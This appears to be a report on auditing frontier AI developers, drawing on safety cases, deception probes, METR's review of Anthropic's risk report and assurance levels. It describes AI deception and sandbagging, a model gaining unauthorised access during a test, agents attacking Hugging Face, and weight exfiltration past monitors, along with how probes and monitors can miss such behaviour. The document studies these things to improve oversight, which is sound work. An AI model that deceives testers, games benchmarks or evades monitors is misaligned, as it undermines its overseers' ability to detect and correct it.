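Seth and Sankarapu present this as a success for interpretability tools, but the experiment didn't isolate the tools' effect. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the successful teams also searched the data and tried to trick the model into revealing its objective. In a follow-up, the researchers found that they could learn a lot about the objective without looking inside the model, by having it write the user's side of a conversation. They had also planted the objective through training documents, which left clues that an accidental objective might not leave. Nobody asked the teams to certify that an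 ordinary model had no hidden objective, which an auditor would have to do.

#### Probes for deception

A linear probe is a simpler tool for detecting deception. Researchers record a model's activations while it gives honest and deceptive answers, then find a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for deception and low for honesty. They can calculate this sum for each new answer and flag the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold.

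Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model with 70 billion weights in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their scenarios included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests. Given one deceptive and one honest answer picked at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96 to 99.9 percent of the time. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers.

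These figures are impressive, but wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers is a high error rate if deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive answers in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. An auditor could use the probe to choose which answers to read, but not to count the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered its performance insufficient as a robust defence.

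*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) later tested lie detectors on tens of thousands of answers and found that they consistently missed some types of lie, especially those a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone. Auditors would most want a probe in those cases. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into features people can often label. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, or even no better than random baselines.

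A developer could also train a model until the probe stops detecting deception, whether or not the model still deceives. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining the probe with two other kinds of evidence. Researchers would alter particular components of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and would compare the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three tests in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, judge the results against pass marks set beforehand, and publish them even if the attempt failed.

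According to the proposal, parts of it are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones. A deeper difficulty is that it covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot would give better evidence for claims that are already partly testable, but it would leave open the worst part of the audit gap, which is whether a model has a hidden objective, because a set of test cases can't decide that.

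### Safety cases

No single test can support a broad claim about safety, so developers have to combine evidence. A safety case does this openly, by splitting a claim into smaller ones and giving the evidence for each. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI coding agent won't copy its own weights out of the company's network unnoticed. Its argument might rest on these claims:

- The agent can't get past the network controls. Testers gave it expert help, and all 50 of its attempts failed.
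- The monitoring system would notice an attempt. Staff staged 100 attempts, and it caught 97.
- The monitoring system covers every session. Its logs match the company's records of computing use.

By the 3/n rule, 50 failures suggest that at most about 6 percent of attempts would get past the controls. Three misses in 100 put the monitor's miss rate below about 8 percent. If the controls and the monitor fail independently, the developer can multiply the two limits:

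0.06 × 0.08 ≈ 0.005,

so about one attempt in 200, at worst, would succeed unnoticed.

This layout lets a reviewer see where to object. An agent clever enough to beat the controls may also be better at hiding from the monitor, in which case the developer can't multiply the two figures. The staff who staged the attempts may have been less inventive than the agent. The limit also applies to each attempt, so an agent that tried 1,000 times could succeed about five times on average. To conclude that the weights are safe, the developer also has to argue that the agent won't try often, which is a claim about its tendencies.

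Some developers and researchers therefore prefer "control" arguments, which assume that a model may be hostile and ask whether the safeguards would contain it anyway. These arguments hold only while the company keeps the safeguards running. Seth and Sankarapu accept them as a complement to inspecting the model, but are more doubtful that safety cases can work for AI as they do for aircraft, which have better-understood failure modes and operating conditions limited by physics.

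#### The Nimrod Review

Even for aircraft, a safety case can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. When BAE Systems handed over its work on the safety case, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

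He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have the people who operate the aircraft write them instead of outside contractors. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, was more sceptical. In a 2011 paper she argued that anyone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby later tried to build that search into the method. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument could be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one.

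Leveson's objection is the hardest to answer for AI, because the developer usually writes the argument and also wants to release the model. Defeaters help only if someone with no stake in the release can propose them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a safety case for frontier models. Its October 2025 trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 version, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), runs to 186 pages and covers models up to July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that the company used only internally. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

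Anthropic based this rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have covert capabilities strong enough to do serious harm unnoticed and that their known misalignment would do little expected harm. It also argued that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Two other claims were that Anthropic had considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model was low.

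The claim about undetected misalignment shows how much such an argument can depend on its reasons being independent. Anthropic supported the claim with four considerations: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It judged that each consideration alone made severe and pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they made it "very unlikely". Four independent reasons can justify that stronger conclusion. But if a model can hide a tendency from tests, the tests of earlier models may have missed it too, so at least two of the four reasons could fail together.

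#### What METR could see

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and ran no new tests. But the internal report they worked from included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards, with no way to find out.

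METR had seen more for some earlier reviews. For the 2025 trial, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic provided passages missing from the public text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

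#### Why METR agreed

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated operation without being caught can't cause a catastrophe that requires one, whatever its tendencies. METR could therefore agree that the risk was low without accepting that the models were well aligned.

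An argument from limited capability will not hold for long, because developers are trying to remove the limits. It is already uncertain, because METR's June tests of Mythos 5 did not find the upper limit of the model's capabilities. If the next model could carry out such an operation, Anthropic's conclusion would have to rest on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found much weaker.

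#### Why METR called the report inadequate

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because if Anthropic would probably have given the same rating to a more dangerous model, readers learn little about this one from the rating.

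Anthropic would accept much of this. Among its limitations, it lists that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment may appear only in untested situations. It also included Claude's review of the argument. A model may well spot errors in reasoning, but a favourable review from the system under suspicion is weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

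Months can pass before even a developer knows what its models have done, which limits how much reassurance a lack of known incidents can give. In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and relied partly on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test. Nobody identified this incident, the fourth case in Anthropic's transcripts, until August. It doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, because the version being tested was unreleased.

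#### More precise claims

METR could disagree more sharply where Anthropic had committed to a threshold. Another section of Anthropic's risk reports covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion on this. METR had far more access in the autumn, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By contrast, when Anthropic writes of pervasive misalignment that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", it is hard to say what evidence would refute the claim.

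Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists than like checkers of such claims. They would form their own hypotheses about how a developer might lose control of a model, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can, so that other researchers could judge both the developer and the evaluator. She asks, for example, whether models score well on alignment benchmarks because they are better aligned or because training has taught them to game the benchmarks. An outside team could investigate that without waiting for a company to make a precise claim, but it would need access to the company's training records to get very far.

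## Which practices carry over to frontier AI, and what has to change?

Practices that check what a company did, such as keeping trustworthy records and investigating accidents, could carry over to frontier AI with fairly small changes. Practices that need a complete specification or a measured failure rate carry over much less well, because a frontier model has neither. Most AI versions of these practices are still voluntary, partial or not yet put into practice.

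### Scaling the evidence to the hazard

Aviation regulators demand the most evidence where a failure would do the most harm. Engineers can grade how harmful a failure would be only if they know what the component is for. A thrust-reverser lock has one function, but a frontier model might write a birthday message in one conversation and look for weak points in a power company's network in the next, so a single grade for the whole model would mean little.

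Developers can grade each hazard, such as a criminal using the model to shut down a hospital's computers, by how much harm would follow if every safeguard failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions of a model without its safeguards, because those tests indicate the worst it could do. Developers can then test most heavily for the worst hazards. They can't adopt aviation's failure limits, because nobody can show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours.

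Developers' own frameworks come closest to grading AI hazards by severity, with capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards as capabilities become more dangerous. But the developer also assigns the grade, as Boeing did when it classed an MCAS failure as "major". An outside check on the grading may help more than another round of tests, because a hazard graded too low gets less scrutiny at every later step.

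### Tracing promises to tests

An aircraft maker has to link every software requirement to a test and every piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a frontier model's weights, but an auditor can link each of a developer's promises to evidence that it was kept. If a framework states that biologists will test each model before release, every release should have a test record that predates it. A safety case is the closest AI equivalent because it links the claims in a whole argument to evidence.

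An auditor may find more by listing every model and configuration in use and looking for the test that covers each one than by starting from the developer's promises. Suppose a developer runs a public chatbot, ten variants for particular customers and an internal coding agent that can change the company's own software. It kept all its promises about testing the chatbot, but nobody tested the coding agent. An auditor who checked only those promises would find nothing wrong, but would notice the missing test by working through the full list.

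Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. They also warn that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a program chains many smaller requests together.

### Fixing the pass mark first

A drug trial's primary endpoint works because the company commits to it before seeing any results. Frontier developers could commit to capability tests the same way, but they can usually choose among many versions of a model. Suppose every version is too dangerous to release, but each has a 10 percent chance of scoring below the danger limit by luck. If the results are independent, a developer that tests ten versions has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one pass.

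A registry for AI tests would therefore have to record which version of the model the developer will test and how many attempts count, as well as the pass mark. It couldn't publish the questions, since developers could train on them. The tester could instead register a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that is calculated from their text and changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, a referee with the questions could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had swapped them.

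Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write their own tests and run them in a secure environment where the developer can't watch. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small systems outside production.

AI tests also become outdated as models improve. Doctors can use the same measure of heart attacks for decades, but METR could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities even with its hardest software tasks. A pass mark may therefore have to apply to only one model, with a procedure for replacing the test before the next model is ready.

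### Records that nobody can quietly change

Medical inspectors rely on records that staff make as they work and can't alter without leaving a trace. AI developers should find such records easier to keep than hospitals do, because their computers can log training runs, tests and releases automatically, but outsiders still need a reason to believe the logs.

A technique called a hash chain can show an auditor whether a developer has altered its log. For each new log entry, the computer calculates a code, called a fingerprint, from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Every evening, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor, which reveals nothing about the log's contents. If the developer rewrites Monday's test result on Thursday, that entry's fingerprint and every later one will change, and the log will no longer match the fingerprints the auditor already holds.

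Fingerprinting a log protects its entries from later changes but doesn't make them true. An engineer can log a test that never took place, or run a model with logging turned off. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logs across all of a company's infrastructure for their highest level of assurance, a level they considered infeasible in January 2026. Nightly fingerprints of a few important logs would be far simpler, and a company could start sending them now.

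### Accounting for all the computing power

Financial auditors write to a client's bank because the bank has little reason to confirm a false balance. An AI auditor could write to the companies that sell a developer chips, rent it computing time or supply its electricity. Even if these companies know nothing about AI safety, they can help establish how much computing power the developer had. The auditor then compares that total with the developer's own list of what it ran, a method called compute accounting. A large unexplained difference may mean that somebody has hidden a training run, or that the developer doesn't know everything its machines are running.

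Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can perform

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the developer's records explain 95 percent of this, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. That is too little for an undeclared run above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but enough for one above the European threshold of 10²⁵. The same records could therefore satisfy a Californian auditor but leave a European auditor unsure whether a run above the threshold went undeclared.

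The estimate depends heavily on how many operations the chips actually performed each second. If the figure was 4.5 × 10¹⁴, the unexplained amount would more than triple. A developer could also spread a hidden run over several quarters, describe training as customer use, or rent chips through another company. Some dangerous changes, such as retraining a finished model to ignore its safeguards, need so little computing power that they could easily go unnoticed in the unexplained 5 percent.

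Compute accounting at this depth is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues call it technically challenging and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to take developers' figures on trust. Even a rough version would be useful, because an auditor who writes to a cloud company can discover a rented data centre missing from the developer's records.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's practice of approving changes to a medical device in advance could suit many of the parts around a general-purpose model, though not the model itself. Developers often adjust the model's standing instructions, the filters on its answers or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that it can leave an audit describing a system nobody uses any more.

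A plan for one filter might let the developer retrain it as long as each new version blocks at least 490 of 500 attacks held back from its training and no more than 1 in 200 ordinary questions. If the developer gave the model access to customers' bank accounts, or replaced it with a more capable one, the plan would no longer apply and the developer would need a new review.

The American frontier laws have no equivalent. California requires a developer to publish material changes to its framework, but only after making them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions on which their findings depend, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software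 would monitor for daily changes.

### Investigating incidents from outside

Air accident investigators need independence, evidence and the power to obtain it. The evidence in frontier AI incidents can be unusually good, because transcripts record what an agent did and often its written reasoning. If the developer has kept the exact model, investigators can also rerun the same situation, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft.

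The closest attempt at an AI accident investigation so far is METR's August 2026 inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, which covered the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of OpenAI's agents. METR is a private non-profit and has no legal power to demand records or a reply to its findings. An accident board would also ask what managers knew beforehand, and some of that evidence came from journalists. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack.

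Finding out about smaller incidents depends on somebody reporting them. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Aviation's confidential reporting system takes the opposite approach by having pilots report mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. A developer that expects punishment has good reason to decide that a near miss was not an incident. An AI version of the aviation system would need a separate body to receive reports and a promise of leniency for companies that report honest mistakes quickly.

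### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these practices in their AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
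| Access | Black-box use of several versions, with written reasoning; a few internal documents | Grey-box use; test logs, compute records and past incidents; interviews across departments | White-box use of all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Everything, plus short-notice inspections of buildings and tests of hardware |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
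| Can't detect | Well-hidden capabilities; undeclared systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Estimated readiness (January 2026) | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

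The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion goes out of date quickly and is weak evidence about the company's other models. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch major training runs as they happen, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. AAL-4 draws on arms control, because the United States and China might one day need to check each other's AI developers without trusting them.

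Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Money is not the main obstacle for the largest companies, since a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on a $5 million audit.

#### The forecast and the events of 2026

By December 2026, several large developers had accepted assessments at roughly AAL-1 or somewhat above it. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot exercise. The pilot covered more than a single product, but the assessment window lasted only a month.

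AAL-2 has been only partly met. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest, with ongoing access to many of the same tools and people as the company's own risk staff. But the announced terms don't specify whether METR will repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests or confirm that the models it studies are the ones customers get, as AAL-2 requires. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1.

Auditors also lack a detailed common method. Staff at AVERI, Brundage's auditing think tank, helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as an early "bronze standard".

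The estimate of early to mid-2026 for AAL-2 therefore looks optimistic by at least several months. AAL-3 is unlikely to be ready by early 2027, since it needs both white-box access to every model and computing records that outsiders can authenticate. Brundage and colleagues made their later dates conditional on large investments starting soon, so the delay may be due more to too little spending than to unworkable methods.

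### The case against borrowing from other industries

Duball reports that President Trump made a short version of this case at the accord's launch, saying it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine the models because "they're very complex". Critics can raise several more specific objections.

Aviation's software standards assume that somebody has written down what the system should do. Even a neural network can meet that condition if its job is narrow enough. Zietsman describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose engineers have a table of correct outputs and can prove that the network matches it for every possible input. The proof is useful only while the table's assumptions, such as perfect sensors, hold. Nobody has such a table for a general-purpose assistant, so a frontier model can't be certified the way the FAA certifies flight software. This is much less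 of a problem for checks on the company, since a financial auditor can find out whether a debt exists without a specification of the ideal business.

Frontier developers also have no long record of failure rates, partly because they replace their models so often. But they can learn from far more use than an aircraft maker can. If an agent completes a million sessions a day for 90 days without a particular failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 30 million sessions. To make that claim, the developer has to search all 90 million sessions well enough to notice the failure, then start again with the next model. Past rates may also be a poor guide to the future. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

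A regulator approves a drug for a stated condition, but people use a frontier model for almost anything. Brundage and colleagues respond by making the company the subject of the audit, including its computers, decisions and unreleased models. Medicine also allows some open-ended use, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Regulators then rely largely on reports of harm, which works tolerably when a drug harms one patient at a time. Waiting for such reports is a bad plan when a model's first serious misuse might affect thousands of people, so auditors would still have to test for the worst uses in advance.

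A more serious objection is that the system itself may deceive its testers. Other industries have had products that behave differently during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and AI testers can similarly study models during ordinary work. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could explain it to investigators. A model might acquire such a tendency in training without anyone intending it, and it might also recognise when testers are studying its ordinary work. Practices borrowed from other industries can limit what a deceptive model can do, but they can't establish that a model isn't deceptive.

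Finally, the regimes in aviation, medicine and finance took decades to build, and legislators often acted only after a disaster, as with thalidomide and Enron. Brundage asked several AI systems to score how closely outsiders examined various technologies over time. In their scores, scrutiny usually either jumped after an incident that killed many people or rose very slowly over decades. Brundage warns readers not to take the details too seriously, and he runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing and whose funders include the AI Underwriting Company.

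This history is a good reason to expect slow progress, but not to think the practices can't work. AI auditors don't have to reinvent random sampling or letters to banks. According to Brundage, outside scrutiny of AI has grown quickly from almost nothing a decade ago.

### Aviation as a template for instructions to AI

In his June 2026 paper, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman tries to avoid the problem of unpredictable models. He accepts that aviation's rules fail for AI systems but argues that they can apply to the documents that govern those systems, such as system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and company policies on using AI. He thinks each document should link each of its claims to evidence, define what counts as proof and state when it expires.

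An expiry condition is sensible and easy to add. A system prompt for a customer-service agent could state that the prompt lapses if the agent gains the power to issue refunds. Somebody would then have to reconsider the prompt. Zietsman also concedes that a complete document can't make a model obey it.

His evidence is much narrower than his conclusions. Five AI models scored 34 files of instructions for AI systems on a scale he designed. In an earlier study with five criteria, 37 percent of the files fell below his threshold. With two more criteria, the figure rose to 94 percent, or 32 of the 34. The increase comes largely from a harder test. Every file scored zero on one of the new criteria, a stated expiry condition, so a file had to average 0.58 on the other six to pass, compared with 0.5 on the original five.

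Zietsman acknowledges that using his own scale to find a gap doesn't validate the scale, and that nobody has linked low scores to actual failures. But he also reports that no published rules in nine industries and five languages require such documents to be complete, and supports this with only a short description of each industry and no method another researcher could repeat. He argues that if aviation lacks such a requirement, its absence in less rigorous industries "follows with certainty". That doesn't follow, because a less rigorous industry could adopt a rule that aviation hasn't needed. His account of banking relies on SR 11-7, which American supervisors had replaced two months earlier.

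He also credits these requirements with making aviation software among the most reliable in any safety-critical field, but he doesn't separate their effect from that of backup systems or decades of learning from accidents. The paper has useful questions to ask about a document, but it provides almost no evidence that documents with better answers make AI systems safer.

### The accord's audit promise, rewritten

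In the White House accord, six AI companies agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator would assess their safety controls. The table rewrites that promise as a verifiable obligation for one control, a system that monitors a company's AI agents for attempts to break into outside computers. The wording and numbers are illustrative and don't come from the accord or its signatories.

| Element | Illustrative wording | Can a company fill it in December 2026? |
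|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Within ten minutes, the monitor flags at least 292 of 300 staged break-in attempts. It flags no more than 10 of 10,000 ordinary sessions. | Partly. A company can set the numbers, but nobody knows how low a miss rate is low enough. |
| Evidence | Logs of all attempts and alerts, a list of every agent in use, and reports of past incidents. The auditor receives a fingerprint of the logs each evening. | Mostly. Outsiders can't yet confirm that the list of agents is complete. |
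| Method | The auditor designs the attempts in secret, registers the pass mark and runs the test over four weeks on randomly chosen agents. A second team repeats 60 attempts. | Yes. |
| Checker | A public body picks the auditor from an accredited list and pays it from a common fund. | No. The accord provides no public body, list or fund. |
| Access | The auditor may use every internal agent and the tools of the company's own risk staff, and may interview anyone. An unjustified refusal counts as a failed test. | Yes, by contract. METR's terms at Anthropic come close. |
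| Consequence | Within 30 days, the auditor reports to the board committee and a named federal office, and publishes the score. If the monitor fails, the company cuts its agents off from the internet until it passes. | Partly. A board can adopt this rule, but no official can enforce it. |

The pass mark of 292 out of 300 makes it unlikely that a weak monitor will pass by luck. A monitor that misses 5 percent of attempts would miss 15 on average, and would have less than a 4 percent chance of missing eight or fewer, as it must to pass. A company that passes can therefore claim with reasonable confidence that its monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 20. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of only 2 percent would fail about 15 percent of the time. The limit on false alarms stops a company from passing with a monitor that flags everything.

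METR lists a smaller version of this work, in which testers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. They looked for weaknesses and didn't score the monitor against a minimum standard, so OpenAI couldn't pass or fail.

The rule on refusals follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who point out that financial auditors already draw unfavourable conclusions when a client withholds evidence without good reason. The result should also expire, perhaps after six months, or sooner if the company changes the monitor or starts using a more capable agent.

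The checker is the hardest element for a company to supply, because an auditor the company chooses itself isn't independent. Commercial auditors also want rules on this. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by one of them, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Its author would benefit from such a market, but the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the concern is justified.

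As for the consequence of an audit, the companies have at least agreed on who will read the auditors' reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that boards would independently review them, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He also called the accord "a start". A board could adopt the clause on internet access at its first committee meeting.

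Even if all six elements were in place, the test would cover only the kinds of attack the auditor thought of, and an agent that knew how the monitor worked might find others. The accord also requires companies to monitor their models' "alignment". Nobody can rewrite that requirement in the same way today, because auditors have no test of a model's real intentions comparable to staging 300 break-ins and counting the alerts.
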